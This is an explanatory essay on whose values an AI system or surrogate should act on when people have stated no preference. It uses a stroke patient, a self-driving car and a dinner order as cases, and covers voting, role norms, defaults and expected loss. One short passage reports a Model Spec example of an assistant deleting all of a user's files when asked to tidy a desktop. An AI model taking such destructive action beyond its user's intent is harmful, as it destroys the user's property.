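# Whose values an AI should act on when people have not stated their preferences

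## What does it mean to choose for people who have not said what they want?

Choosing for someone who has not said what they want is an old problem in medicine and a newer one in artificial intelligence (AI). Doctors meet it whenever a patient arrives unconscious. Engineers meet it because the systems they build affect people who never gave those systems an instruction. AI researchers treat it as part of value alignment, the task of making AI systems act in line with human values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, adds a point about speed: if powerful systems work faster than people can direct them, they will have to make sound decisions by default, including in situations nobody foresaw. A default is what a system does for a person who has stated no preference. A stated preference is what a person has said they want on the matter at hand, in a form the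 system can use. (A wish that someone once mentioned to a friend doesn't count as stated if the system has no way of learning about it.)

Suppose a seventy-year-old woman is unconscious after a stroke. She will probably die within days unless doctors put her on a ventilator, and if she survives, she may have a severe disability. She never wrote down what she would want. Her daughter is on the way to the hospital, and her phone holds ten years of messages.

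Or suppose a self-driving car comes round a bend and two pedestrians are in the road, too close for it to stop in time. The car can swerve to miss either one, but not both. Its cameras show that one looks about eighty and the other about twenty. The software has no information about who they are, and neither has had any dealings with the company that wrote it.

The last case is much milder. A user asks an AI assistant to order dinner for eight. The assistant has a long history with the user, who likes steak, but none with the seven guests, one of whom may be vegetarian or allergic to nuts. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the general question of whether only the user should count, or whether developers should also find ways to factor in the preferences and well-being of other people.

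### Why a preference may be missing

The dinner guests have preferences about food, and the assistant lacks them only because nobody asked. Seven short messages would fix that.

Nobody can ask the woman in the hospital what she wants. She may well have had a view about ventilators, and there may be evidence of it in her messages or her daughter's memory, but she can't confirm it. Waiting sometimes helps, though after a bad stroke the decision often can't wait. Under the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2005), which covers England and Wales, whoever is deciding should consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision, in case it can wait until then.

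The pedestrians are awake and could answer a question, but the car's software has perhaps a second to act. It also cannot identify them, so it cannot use any records they have left behind. Even if the software knew what each pedestrian wanted, their preferences would conflict, since each would presumably want the car to miss them. Resolving that conflict requires some view about what it means to treat two people equally.

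People may also not have formed a preference yet. The woman may never have thought about ventilators, in which case she had no preference for the hospital to record. If doctors could wake her and ask, she might form a preference in answering rather than report one she already had.

This may sound like a philosopher's worry, but psychologists have good experimental evidence for it. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct their preferences at the moment someone asks for them. In one of the experiments, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers saw pairs of bets like these:

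- an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24;
- a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5.

The two bets are each worth nine chips on average. The gamblers first chose the bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They split about evenly on the choice, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet then put a higher price on the long shot. Which bet they preferred depends on whether we go by their choices or their prices, and there is no obvious reason to favour either.

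Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit this result. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, designed a study to address them, and found the same reversals. Later economists made the reversals disappear, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, and a patient deciding about a ventilator for the first time has had no such practice.

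This probably does not carry over completely from casino chips to intensive care. Someone whose religion forbids blood transfusions is likely to refuse one however a doctor phrases the question. But many medical choices are less settled than that, and even a firm answer can change. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) centres on the case of a twelve-year-old who refuses a heart transplant, knowing that she will probably die without it. The case is modelled on a real British patient, Hannah Jones, who later accepted the transplant and said at eighteen that she was glad she had changed her mind.

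What a system should do about silence depends heavily on the reason for it. Asking solves all or nearly all of the problem with the dinner guests, but it can't solve the problem of an unformed preference, because the way the question is asked may shape the answer. In practice, the reasons overlap and look identical from outside. The woman's silence, for example, is the same whether she held a firm view that nobody recorded or had no view at all.

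### Four things "what someone wants" can mean

Even plentiful evidence about a person may support different conclusions about what they want, because people use "preference" to mean different things. Besides stated preferences, there are revealed preferences, which a person's conduct shows. An inferred preference is what a system concludes a person would want, based on evidence other than their own statement on the matter, such as their conduct, their old emails, or what similar people said in a survey. An idealised preference is what the person would want if they were informed and had thought it through.

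Retirement saving shows how stated, revealed and idealised preferences can differ. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes a company where two-thirds of the workers who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those undersavers said they planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Their stated preference was to save more, while their revealed preference was to carry on as before. A system that had only the payroll records would infer that they were content. The idealised preference is fairly clear in some cases. Many employers match what a worker puts in, and a worker over 59½ can withdraw the money without penalty, so a worker of that age who passes up the match is turning down free money.

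Why would anyone behave like this? Beshears and his colleagues give a simple model. Say that an investment costs 4 units of effort now and brings a benefit of 6 one period later, and that a person gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. Looked at from a month away, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so the investment is worth

½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1,

and the person plans to make it. When the day comes, the cost is no longer in the future and gets its full weight:

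½ × 6 − 4 = −1.

A person may put something off while sincerely planning to do it next month. Someone with this pattern has two competing sets of revealed preferences, and observing their behavior for longer won't show which set should take priority.

What people do can be a misleading guide to what they want, although economists have historically tended to trust it over what people say. In a government survey, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, but an assistant that learned only from their shopping would keep ordering cigarettes. Gabriel points out that many different goals can explain the same behaviour. The user in the dinner case may order steak because they love it, or because the restaurant near their office serves little else. Behaviour is also evidence only about choices people have faced, so it is least useful in emergencies. The woman in the hospital, for example,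 has probably never had to choose whether to go on a ventilator. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) raises the related problem that developers who train AI on records of people's choices often can't see the constraints on those choices.

Idealised preferences avoid some of these errors, but nobody can observe what a person would want if fully informed, so somebody has to decide which of the person's actual wishes to correct and how. Informed people can also want bad things. Gabriel cites the philosopher David Hume for the view that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harming oneself or others.

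### The order that medicine follows

Medicine has had to turn these distinctions into a procedure. When a patient can't decide, someone else has to, and that person is the surrogate. The American Medical Association (AMA), in the AMA's *Decisions for Adult Patients Who Lack Capacity*, gives the role to whomever the patient designated, and otherwise to a family member or someone else close to the patient. For the stroke patient this would be the daughter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the orthodox order in which a surrogate should look for an answer:

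1. Follow the patient's advance directive, if there is one.
2. If there isn't, use substituted judgment: decide as the patient would have decided.
3. If too little is known for that, use the best-interests standard: decide by what is best for the patient, all things considered.

The order is based on the idea that a person's own choices should take priority over other people's views of what is good for them, even after the person has lost the ability to choose.

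An advance directive is normally a document in which a person states, while able to, how they want to be treated later, though the AMA's *Advance Directives* (2022) also counts spoken statements. Following it assumes that the person foresaw roughly the situation they are now in. It also assumes that their earlier self has the right to bind their later one, which is debatable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who values her intellect and asks doctors not to prolong her life if she develops dementia. Once she has dementia, she no longer cares about her intellect and enjoys gardening and music. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that her earlier wishes should govern once she can no longer run her life by her own convictions. Agnieszka Jaworska replied that as long as she still values things, what she values now has authority, even if she needs help to act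 on it.

Wilkinson and colleagues point out that substituted judgment combines a factual question about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances with a moral claim that the right decision is the one she would have made. The AMA tells surrogates to work from evidence such as the patient's views about how life should be lived and her attitudes to sickness and suffering. This assumes that there is an answer to find, but there is none if she never formed a preference and her values don't settle the matter. It also assumes that the surrogate can find the answer, although relatives often guess wrong. The guess can't be checked for certain even if the patient recovers, because, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) note in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, nobody can be sure that what she says afterwards is what she would have said before.

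The best-interests standard assumes that some things are good for a person whether or not she would have chosen them, and that other people can tell what they are. The AMA's list includes pain, the likely benefit, any impairment the treatment may cause, and quality of life "as experienced by the patient". For a newborn, there is nothing else to consider. For the stroke patient, these considerations may not settle much, because the hard question is how to weigh a longer life against a lower quality of life, and people differ on that. Earp and colleagues say that in many cases no option is medically superior, and the choice depends on the patient's own values. A surrogate who uses the best-interests standard because she doesn't know the patient's values may therefore still need to know them.

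Not every legal system uses this order. In England and Wales, decisions for people who lack capacity are based on their best interests, and the notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* state that this is not a test of what the person would have wanted. The decision-maker still weighs the person's past wishes, beliefs and values along with everything else, but no factor has automatic priority. A doctor in Boston might ask the daughter what her mother would have said, while a doctor in Leeds would ask that too but base the decision on what is best for her mother overall.

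Both approaches were made for one patient at a time. They fit the dinner guests badly because it is easier to ask the guests what they want. They fit the pedestrians worse, because neither has a surrogate on the scene and what is best for one is terrible for the other.

### Doing nothing is also a default

A system can't avoid choosing for people who have said nothing, because doing nothing also affects them. If the doctors wait to find out what the stroke patient wants, she will probably die, the same result as if she had refused the ventilator. If the car's software has no rule about pedestrians it can't avoid, the car stays in its lane and hits whoever is standing there. If the assistant ignores the guests, they all get steak. Anyone who makes inaction the default still has to defend that choice. The idea that letting a harm happen is less bad than causing one may be a good argument for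 it in some cases.

Medicine already has an explicit rule for emergencies. The AMA's *Code of Medical Ethics Chapter 2* permits doctors to start treatment without consent when a decision is urgent and neither the patient nor a surrogate can take part. As soon as they can, doctors should then inform the patient or surrogate and get consent to continue.

Defaults also matter when people are able to speak up. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed how new employees joined the retirement plan. Employees had the same options either way. When they had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, between 86% and 96% were.

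Even if the company required everyone to choose, some employees might not. One firm told new employees that they had to decide within 30 days, and about 95% did, some only after repeated reminders. The firm still needed an outcome for the remaining 5%, and it left them out of the plan. The stroke patient and the two pedestrians are in the same position as that 5%, except that nobody can remind them in time.

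## Whose values could fill the gap?

When hospital software recommends a ventilator for a patient who never said whether they wanted one, or an assistant orders steak for seven people it knows nothing about, the choice reflects somebody's values. These could be the developer's, the user's, those of most people, or those the affected person would hold on reflection. They could also be principles that people with different values would all accept.

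### The developer's values

The best argument for using the developer's values is practical. Only the developer is certain to be present before the choice arises, and it knows better than anyone what the system can do. It is also the party that people can blame or sue when a self-driving car hits someone.

But nobody gave the company this authority. A firm with users all over the world would be applying one set of moral views to people who don't share them, and it may have a financial interest in the answer. OpenAI raised a similar worry in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. It considered training its models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, and concluded that this would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

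OpenAI has to set defaults for its models. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the models should behave, combines top-level rules with defaults. Users can override the defaults, and so can developers who build products on the models. The company believes that these defaults help in many cases and accepts that they won't suit everyone.

This works fairly well for a silent user, who can change a default they dislike. It works less well for the dinner guests, who are neither users nor developers and so can't override anything. They depend on the top-level rules and on whatever the user thinks to ask for.

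The Spec also has an example of an unstated wish. A user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop", and it deletes all the files. The user never asked it to keep them, presumably because it didn't occur to them that they needed to. OpenAI treats this as a risk of the assistant misunderstanding its task. Under the first version of the rules, described in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, models were supposed to ask clarifying questions when necessary and to protect "people's privacy", a phrase broad enough to cover people who aren't users.

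In 2023, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a short list of principles that drew partly on the United Nations' declaration of human rights. One principle required the model to choose the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive to a non-western audience. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, object that prompts like this are a poor substitute for the perspectives of the people concerned. Their objection is fair, because the model has to guess what a non-western audience would find offensive, and that audience includes most of the world.

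### The user's or the operator's values

Users and operators (the businesses or institutions that deploy the system) have at least asked for something, and can object if the result is wrong. When an unstated preference concerns the user's own affairs, it seems right to infer it from whatever else the system knows about the user, since most of us wouldn't want a software company's moral views to determine personal choices such as what we have for dinner.

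The objection to using the user's values is that the user often isn't the person affected. The host's love of steak isn't evidence of what the guests want to eat. A hospital using decision software may be short of intensive-care beds, which gives it a reason to hope that the stroke patient would have refused the ventilator. People also have preferences about how others should live. Gabriel points out that a system that counts these automatically may restrict other people's freedom, and that some of these preferences are malicious. So a system that serves its user still needs limits, and they can't come only from the user.

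### The majority's values

If a system has no information about someone and must choose between two options, the one most people want is more likely to be what that person wants. Majority voting also treats people as equals, and more of them live under rules they support.

Developers already use something like a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, raters compare pairs of responses. A second model learns to predict which responses the raters favour, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that this model scores highly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that pooling many raters' comparisons in this way is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every alternative they rank below it.

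A vote can go wrong when voters are asked the wrong question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, but that doesn't show whether the copying is fair to the writers, who might reasonably claim a veto. A vote can also go wrong when voters overlook a harm. If most raters don't notice some kinds of antisemitic trope, a model trained on their ratings will almost certainly cause harm. One remedy is to choose raters from the people a harm would affect most, or even to give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. That doesn't help much with the dinner guests, since nobody knows which of them would object.

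There may not be a majority to follow, either. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 answers from English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, who each described in two to five sentences how an AI model should always behave. Truthfulness came up most often, in 49% of the answers, followed by friendliness and support at 23%, then usefulness and politeness at 22% each.

Even the 49% didn't all want the same thing. Some asked for expert consensus, while others asked for facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. About 15% mentioned whether an AI should seem human. Of those, 57% wanted it to seem human and 33% didn't.

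These figures probably make people look more divided than they are. Respondents wrote about 40 words on average and probably put down whatever came to mind first, so someone who didn't mention honesty may still want it. Sorting the answers also took a good deal of judgment. Two people who coded the same sample had an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

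The most useful finding here is that respondents often separated what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request. One wrote that it "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". The researchers didn't count how many people made this distinction, and the question had invited them to say how the AI should adapt to different contexts, so it's hard to know how many would have made it unprompted.

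The difference between what people want by default and what they want only on request matters a lot when they haven't stated a preference. A novelist who asks an AI for brutal criticism has told it how to treat her manuscript, but not how to treat the manuscript of a stranger who hasn't asked for that. A record of which response a rater preferred doesn't show whether the rater wanted it as a default or only on request, so a developer who bases defaults on such records may get them wrong even if the ratings were sincere.

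### What the affected person would want on reflection

This option at least relies on the values of the person the decision affects. The stroke patient's life depends on the decision, and a system that acts on what she would want if she were well informed can ignore her misconceptions about ventilators while keeping her values. In principle, it could do the same for each of the dinner guests.

Nobody can observe idealised preferences, though. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a person may have more than one set of them, with no neutral way to choose between the sets. This second problem is probably harder to solve.

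When people change their minds because they have learned something, there is reason to prefer the later view. But people also change through drift, through deliberate effort, or by adapting to hard circumstances, and then the later view is no better informed than the earlier one. For example, a woman might know all the facts both before a stroke and two years into the disability it caused, and still change her mind about being put on a ventilator.

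Idealising also does nothing to resolve a conflict like the one between the two pedestrians.

### Whose instructions do people want an AI to follow?

In a survey published in 2023, researchers put several of these candidates to 1,000 Americans. They described three imaginary systems: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. For each one, participants considered five possible sources for its instructions. Some questions asked how people should design the system, and others how far the participant would trust it. From most to least popular, the results were roughly as follows:

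1. Think through many possible outcomes and do what the AI believes is best for society.
2. Ask a wide range of people what they prefer, or do what the users would do if they had a very long time to think (about equally popular).
3. Follow the values of the people using the system.
4. Do whatever the company that made it wants.

The users' own values did well for the assistant and the robot but worse for the government adviser, probably because the adviser's users are officials, while its advice affects everyone else.

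The most reliable result is probably that the company came last. The win for "best for society" is harder to interpret, because the phrase sounds good to almost anyone who fills in their own idea of what is best. The researchers' earlier surveys give some reason to suspect this happened, because participants expected every method of settling moral disagreements, from democracy to long reflection, to lead to the view they already held.

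The descriptions also made the systems easy to trust. The assistant was "extremely wise and powerful", and all three systems were very good at carrying out the intent of their instructions. Yet participants in the earlier surveys were less confident of good policy when smart, benevolent AIs made the decisions instead of humans, which is hard to reconcile with the winning answer here. The researchers ran the survey before ChatGPT came out, so most participants had probably never used anything like the systems in question. None of the five options singled out people who are affected by an AI but don't use it. These people were included only as part of "society" or the "wide range of people".

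### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel thinks it is a mistake to look for the correct moral theory and build it into machines. One reason is that we probably don't have it. Every leading theory either leaves too much undecided or, in some known cases, gives answers that most people find very hard to accept.

Gabriel's main argument would hold even if we had the true moral theory. Billions of people would still hold different views, many of them reasonable, and evidence and argument wouldn't persuade them all. A developer who built the theory into powerful systems would be imposing it on everyone else. Gabriel therefore asks instead what would be a fair way to choose the principles, given that people disagree about morality.

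He considers three ways to choose these values. The first is to look for principles that people already share for different reasons, and human rights are the best example. A Muslim, a Confucian and an atheist may each reject torture on their own grounds. The second is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. The third is to combine people's actual views through voting and public debate. But social choice theorists, who study how to turn individual views into collective decisions, have shown that no method of doing this meets every reasonable condition.

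Agreement on principles can be shallow. Gabriel cites a comparison of 84 sets of guidelines for AI ethics, which found that they converged on five ideas, including fairness and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what those ideas meant and whom they applied to. People from Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America also had little part in writing them.

Such principles can leave a lot undecided, as the stroke patient's case shows. Nearly everyone would agree that she has a right to medical care and a right not to have unwanted things done to her body. But whether the ventilator is care or an unwanted intrusion depends on what she wants, which nobody knows.

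Fairness is itself a moral idea, so a critic could also object that Gabriel has only shifted the disagreement to what counts as fair. That is true, but this disagreement may be easier to resolve, because people who will never agree on whether life is sacred do sometimes agree on how to hold a vote.

### The case against preferences

The candidates so far have mostly been different people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target.

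Part of their case concerns how AI researchers work out preferences from behaviour. A common model gives the probability that a person makes a choice *c* as

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of *c*),

where β stands for how rational the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose what is best by their own lights. The model allows for mistakes, but only as random noise around the best choice. Real mistakes often run in one direction, as with the workers who kept putting off their retirement saving. Behaviour alone can't even rule out that someone is systematically acting against their own preferences, and adding a rule that favours simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem.

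The deeper objection is that a ranking of preferences leaves out the values and reasons behind them. Suppose the stroke patient's daughter remembers her mother saying she never wanted to end up in hospital. Her mother may have been afraid of pain, of being a burden, or of losing her independence. Good sedation might relieve a fear of pain, but if she was afraid of losing her independence, the likely disability matters much more than the ventilator does. A system that had recorded only "prefers home to hospital" couldn't tell which of these she feared.

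Some preferences are also incomplete. A person may value both living longer and living independently without having a rate at which they would trade one for the other. A system that gives every outcome a single score will still rank the options.

Despite this critique, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept single scores for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are happy to trade quality against price. They also accept that preferences are good evidence of what people value. An economist might reply that we can keep relying on preferences if we leave out some choices, such as those made under addiction. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) answers that deciding which choices to leave out takes a judgment about what is good for people, which the preferences themselves can't supply.

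### Norms that fit the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should aim to meet the standards that fit its social role. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would.

Role norms are a promising guide when people have not stated their preferences, because many of these norms work without any information about the individual. A competent caterer with eight unknown guests asks about allergies or, if there's no time to ask, includes something nearly anyone can eat. A careful driver stops for a pedestrian without needing to know what that pedestrian values. The emergency rule in medicine, which allows urgent treatment when nobody can consent, is also a role norm.

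Under the proposal, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and is wary of applying a preference from one context to another. When someone faces a hard choice, it helps them make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It pays attention to the values behind a request. It also respects people other than its user and refuses to harm them.

An assistant like that wouldn't use the host's history with steak to guess what the guests want. The advice about hard choices is less useful in the hospital case, where the woman can't make an informed decision and the doctors can't leave the matter undecided.

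Role norms have other limits. The rules of the road were written to prevent collisions and are little help to a driver who can only choose whom to hit. New kinds of system may not have a settled role yet. Existing norms can also be bad. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many are oppressive.

To solve this last problem, they propose that the people with a stake in a system negotiate its norms. Where no agreement exists, the system could follow norms that those people *would* agree to. They expect this to be easier than ranking every possible outcome, since people need to settle only a limited set of standards. That may be true, but a hypothetical agreement is still a guess about what absent people would accept. It has the same weakness as guessing what the stroke patient would have decided, but for a whole population.

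Edelman and colleagues criticise the current practice of writing values in plain text and relying on a language model to interpret them. Their examples are Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, and OpenAI's Model Spec. Vague principles fail in new situations and need constant patching. For example, an AI moderator with a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who are reclaiming one. Edelman and colleagues favour representing values in a more structured way that includes the reasons behind them, but they concede that this approach is still mostly theoretical.

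### When a group should withhold its consent

A more modest approach is to rule out the options that nobody could defend and leave the final choice for later. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically. Each person scores every option and approves of those that reach their own cut-off. The group withholds its consent from an option on any of three grounds.

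The option fails if fewer than a fixed share of people approve of it. The right share depends on the setting, and might be 40% in one and 90% in another.

**Disproportionate cost to a minority.** A group can block an option if none of its members approves of it and they all rank it near the bottom. How near depends on the size of the group. If *s* people out of *n* want to block an option, the share of options that every one of them prefers to it must be greater than

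1 − *s*/*n*.

With 100 people and ten options, a group of 30 can block an option only if all of them prefer at least eight others to it, while five are enough for a group of 60.

**A clearly better alternative.** If everyone approves of some option, then any option that even one person disapproves of fails.

Each ground catches cases that the others miss. Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets, one of which has 319 cases where people ranked four AI responses to an ethical question and could mark any of them as unacceptable. In 50 of the 319 cases, a simple majority rule let through a response that a minority was entitled to block. In 52, the minority rule alone let through a response that less than half the group approved of. In 175 cases, there was a response that everyone approved of, and four rules that lacked the third ground each let through a worse one in at least 132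 of them. Dong and colleagues also constructed a combined rule that respects all three grounds.

All of this assumes that people have given their views, and given them truthfully. If some people haven't answered, applying the first ground requires deciding how to count their silence. Suppose that 40 people out of 100 approve of an option, 10 disapprove and 50 have said nothing. The option has 90% support if silence means approval, 40% if it means disapproval, and 80% if we count only those who answered. Under a majority rule, the option passes unless silence counts as disapproval.

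The protection for minorities weakens more, because a group blocks an option by disapproving of it and ranking it low, which people who have stated no preferences haven't done. The guest with a nut allergy can't block the satay unless somebody assumes that such a guest might exist.

The third ground holds up best. If the restaurant has a dish that practically anyone can eat, the assistant has a good reason not to order eight steaks. To see this, it needs to know something about people in general, but nothing about these particular guests.

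The car would still face a problem if it knew both pedestrians' preferences. If each finds it unacceptable to be hit but barely acceptable for the car to hit the other, the combined rule rejects both options. A committee could then look for a third option, but the car has only these two.

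## Should the system ask, use one default for everyone, or tailor the default to each person?

The assistant ordering dinner can do something the car's software can't, which is to ask. If the guests answer, nobody has to decide whose values should stand in for theirs. But asking takes time, and some people don't reply. Legal scholars have studied the alternatives for years, mostly in connection with contracts, pensions and privacy settings. Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, compares three approaches:

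- active choice, where everyone has to state a preference;
- an impersonal default, where everyone who says nothing gets the same thing;
- a personalised default, where each person who says nothing gets what seems likely to suit them, given what is known about them.

For the dinner, active choice means messaging all seven guests. An impersonal default might be mushroom risotto for everyone, while a personalised default would depend on what the assistant could find out about each guest's eating habits.

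Sunstein thinks the best approach depends on how much time and effort deciding takes, and on how much it harms people to end up with something they didn't want. A single default for everyone works well when people want much the same thing or find the subject confusing. Asking people to choose works better when they differ and understand the question, or when whoever would set the default is badly informed or has a stake in the outcome. Sunstein most favours personalised defaults, which he thinks offer nearly all the advantages of asking without the burden, provided they are accurate, the people setting them are trustworthy, and anyone can opt out.

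The choice of default matters even when anyone can opt out, because people tend to stay with the default, as the retirement plans showed. Sunstein gives several reasons, including that people put off deciding, take the default as advice from someone who knows better, and treat any departure from it as a loss. He tested the last reason on law students, who imagined starting a job at $120,000 a year. About 75 of them said how much pay they would give up for two extra weeks of holiday, and the median answer was $6,000. Another 75 or so imagined that the law already gave them those two weeks unless they agreed to sell them, and their median price was $13,000.

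This makes it hard to tell from people's silence whether a default suits them, because the default may have changed what they want. People with strong preferences do override defaults. In the United States, both spouses keep their own surnames by default, yet about 80% of women change theirs when they marry. In a British savings plan that started employees at an unusually high contribution rate of 12%, only about a quarter were still paying that rate a year later. But those who stayed at 12% tended to earn less, and it seems unlikely that lower earners were the most eager to save that much.

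### What asking costs

Asking is probably the most respectful option for the dinner guests, but few people buying a phone would want to choose every setting before they could make a call. If the questions are technical, people may also make worse choices than a competent designer would make for them. Sunstein quotes the economist Esther Duflo, who observes that richer people have to take less responsibility for their own lives because so much is already taken care of for them.

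In another paper, Sunstein argues that forcing people to choose when they would rather not is a kind of paternalism. He suggests asking them but letting them take a default instead of answering. He has also described demands on people's limited attention as an intrusion on their autonomy. One question about nuts is a small intrusion, but an assistant that handles a hundred small tasks a day could easily ask more questions than its user will tolerate.

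The way a question is asked can also influence the answer. In one experiment that Sunstein describes, people imagined an employer's flu-shot programme. More of them said they would get the shot when they had to tick yes or no than when they could leave a single box blank. The share who said yes was highest when the "no" option mentioned a greater risk of flu and the loss of a $50 saving.

### Defaults based on personal data

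In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data*, Porat and Strahilevitz (2014) work out how personalised defaults might operate in law. Their main example is inheritance. When someone dies without a will, the law divides their property by a fixed formula, but studies of wills have found that 55% of married fathers leave everything to their spouse, compared with 34% of married mothers. A crude personalised default would therefore use one formula for men and another for women.

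Porat and Strahilevitz's more ambitious proposal is to give a small group of "guinea pigs" plenty of information and time to make a choice. Everyone else then gets the choice made by the guinea pigs whose characteristics and past behaviour most resemble their own. This has an advantage over inferring people's wishes from their shopping, because the copied choices are informed. But it still assumes that people whose recorded characteristics and behaviour are similar will want the same things. They make a similar assumption about wills, that people who write them want much the same as people who don't, and they say someone should test it. People who die without a will tend to be younger and poorer, so their wishes may differ.

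Accuracy isn't the only concern. A default that gave wives their husbands' surnames would match what most American women choose, but Sunstein rejects it as discriminatory. Porat and Strahilevitz reject it too, though they are more open to a formula that combines many characteristics, such as education and age at marriage. Such a formula may be more accurate, but it could still depend heavily on sex without anyone noticing.

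A personalised default also requires someone to collect the data. Porat and Strahilevitz suggest using a person's data to work out how much they care about privacy, then switching off tracking for those who care a lot. But the system would have to study these people before it could learn that they object to being studied. Birnhack (2020), in *Personalized Privacy*, replies to the proposal that people have the right to decide what happens to data about them. A single privacy setting won't satisfy everyone either. Strahilevitz and Luguri (2019) surveyed American adults and found that their preferences varied even about common uses of their data.

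People also change, though Porat and Strahilevitz argue that adult personality is fairly stable. They cite a study that followed people from age 33 to 42 and found average correlations of about 0.8 between their earlier and later traits. Some people could still change a great deal, so Porat and Strahilevitz would let anyone reject personalisation, and they are open to using it only for people who opt in. Another worry is that defaults based on past choices give people more of the same. *Affording Choice*, a review in New Rambler Review, argues that Sunstein concedes too much to this worry, since a designer could build some variety into the default.

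### Choosing the option with the lowest expected loss

Sunstein usually advises picking the default that most people would choose if they were well informed. He makes an exception when the minority cares much more. If 55% of people slightly prefer one option and 45% strongly prefer another, he would probably choose the second as the default.

Under a rule from decision theory, the system calculates each option's expected loss, which is the chance that the option is wrong for the person multiplied by the loss if it is. The system then chooses the option with the lowest expected loss.

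Say that 70% of patients like the stroke patient would want option A, comfort care without a ventilator, and 30% would want option B, the ventilator. Wrongly giving A costs 5, because someone who wanted to live dies. Wrongly giving B costs 1, because someone has unwanted treatment until the doctors stop it. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The expected losses are

A: 0.3 × 5 = 1.5

B: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

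The doctors should use the ventilator, even though most patients like her wouldn't want it.

Now suppose her records show that she belongs to a group in which only 10% would want the ventilator. Then the losses are

A: 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

B: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9,

and the choice flips to comfort care. If *p* is the chance that she would want the ventilator, comfort care has the lower expected loss when

5*p* < 1 − *p*,

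which means when *p* is below one in six.

With the same numbers, the best option before anyone looks at her records has an expected loss of 0.7. A perfectly reliable answer would reduce that to zero, so the doctors should ask if asking adds a loss of less than 0.7. Sunstein (2017), in *Default Rules Are Better Than Active Choosing (Often)*, likewise treats the choice between asking and using a default as a form of cost–benefit analysis.

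Real answers are less reliable. If the answer is right 90% of the time, whichever option the patient would want, acting on it has an expected loss of 0.22, so the answer is worth 0.48. If it is right less than about 68% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the doctors should use the ventilator whatever the answer is. A daughter who is only guessing could easily be right less often than that.

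To compare all three of Sunstein's approaches, suppose that records sort patients into two equal groups. In one, 10% would want the ventilator, and in the other, 50% would, so the overall figure is still 30%.

| Approach | Expected loss per patient | Further cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator for everyone | 0.7 | None |
| Comfort care for the 10% group, ventilator for the 50% group | 0.5 | Collecting and using the records |
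| Ask each patient | 0, if the answers are reliable | Asking |

Tailoring the default saves 0.2 per patient, so it is worthwhile only if the burden of using the records, including any loss of privacy, is less than that. If asking is possible and its burden is less than 0.5, asking is better than either default.

### Who decides how bad a mistake is?

The percentages in this example could come from a survey, but the 5 and the 1 are moral judgments. Someone who thinks that keeping a person alive against her wishes is just as bad as letting her die against them would set the two losses equal. That would raise the threshold from one in six to one in two and make comfort care the default for the original group, even though nobody has learned anything new about the patients. So whoever sets the losses has already partly decided whose values to use.

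The patient's own view of how bad each mistake is would be better to use, but people who don't know whether she would want a ventilator probably don't know how strongly she would feel about it either. An average of other people's views can stand in for hers, though it will be badly wrong for a patient with an unusual religious conviction. Using an average also assumes that people can place dying and unwanted treatment on a single scale, which some can't.

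Averages can also hide who bears the losses. In the example, tailoring the default lowers the expected loss, but ten of every hundred patients in the 10% group die without a ventilator they would have wanted. The impersonal default would have given all ten the ventilator. A hospital may reasonably decide that these deaths matter more than lowering the expected loss by 0.2.

The percentages are also less meaningful for people who haven't formed a preference, since their answers may depend on how someone puts the question.

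### Reversible choices and delay

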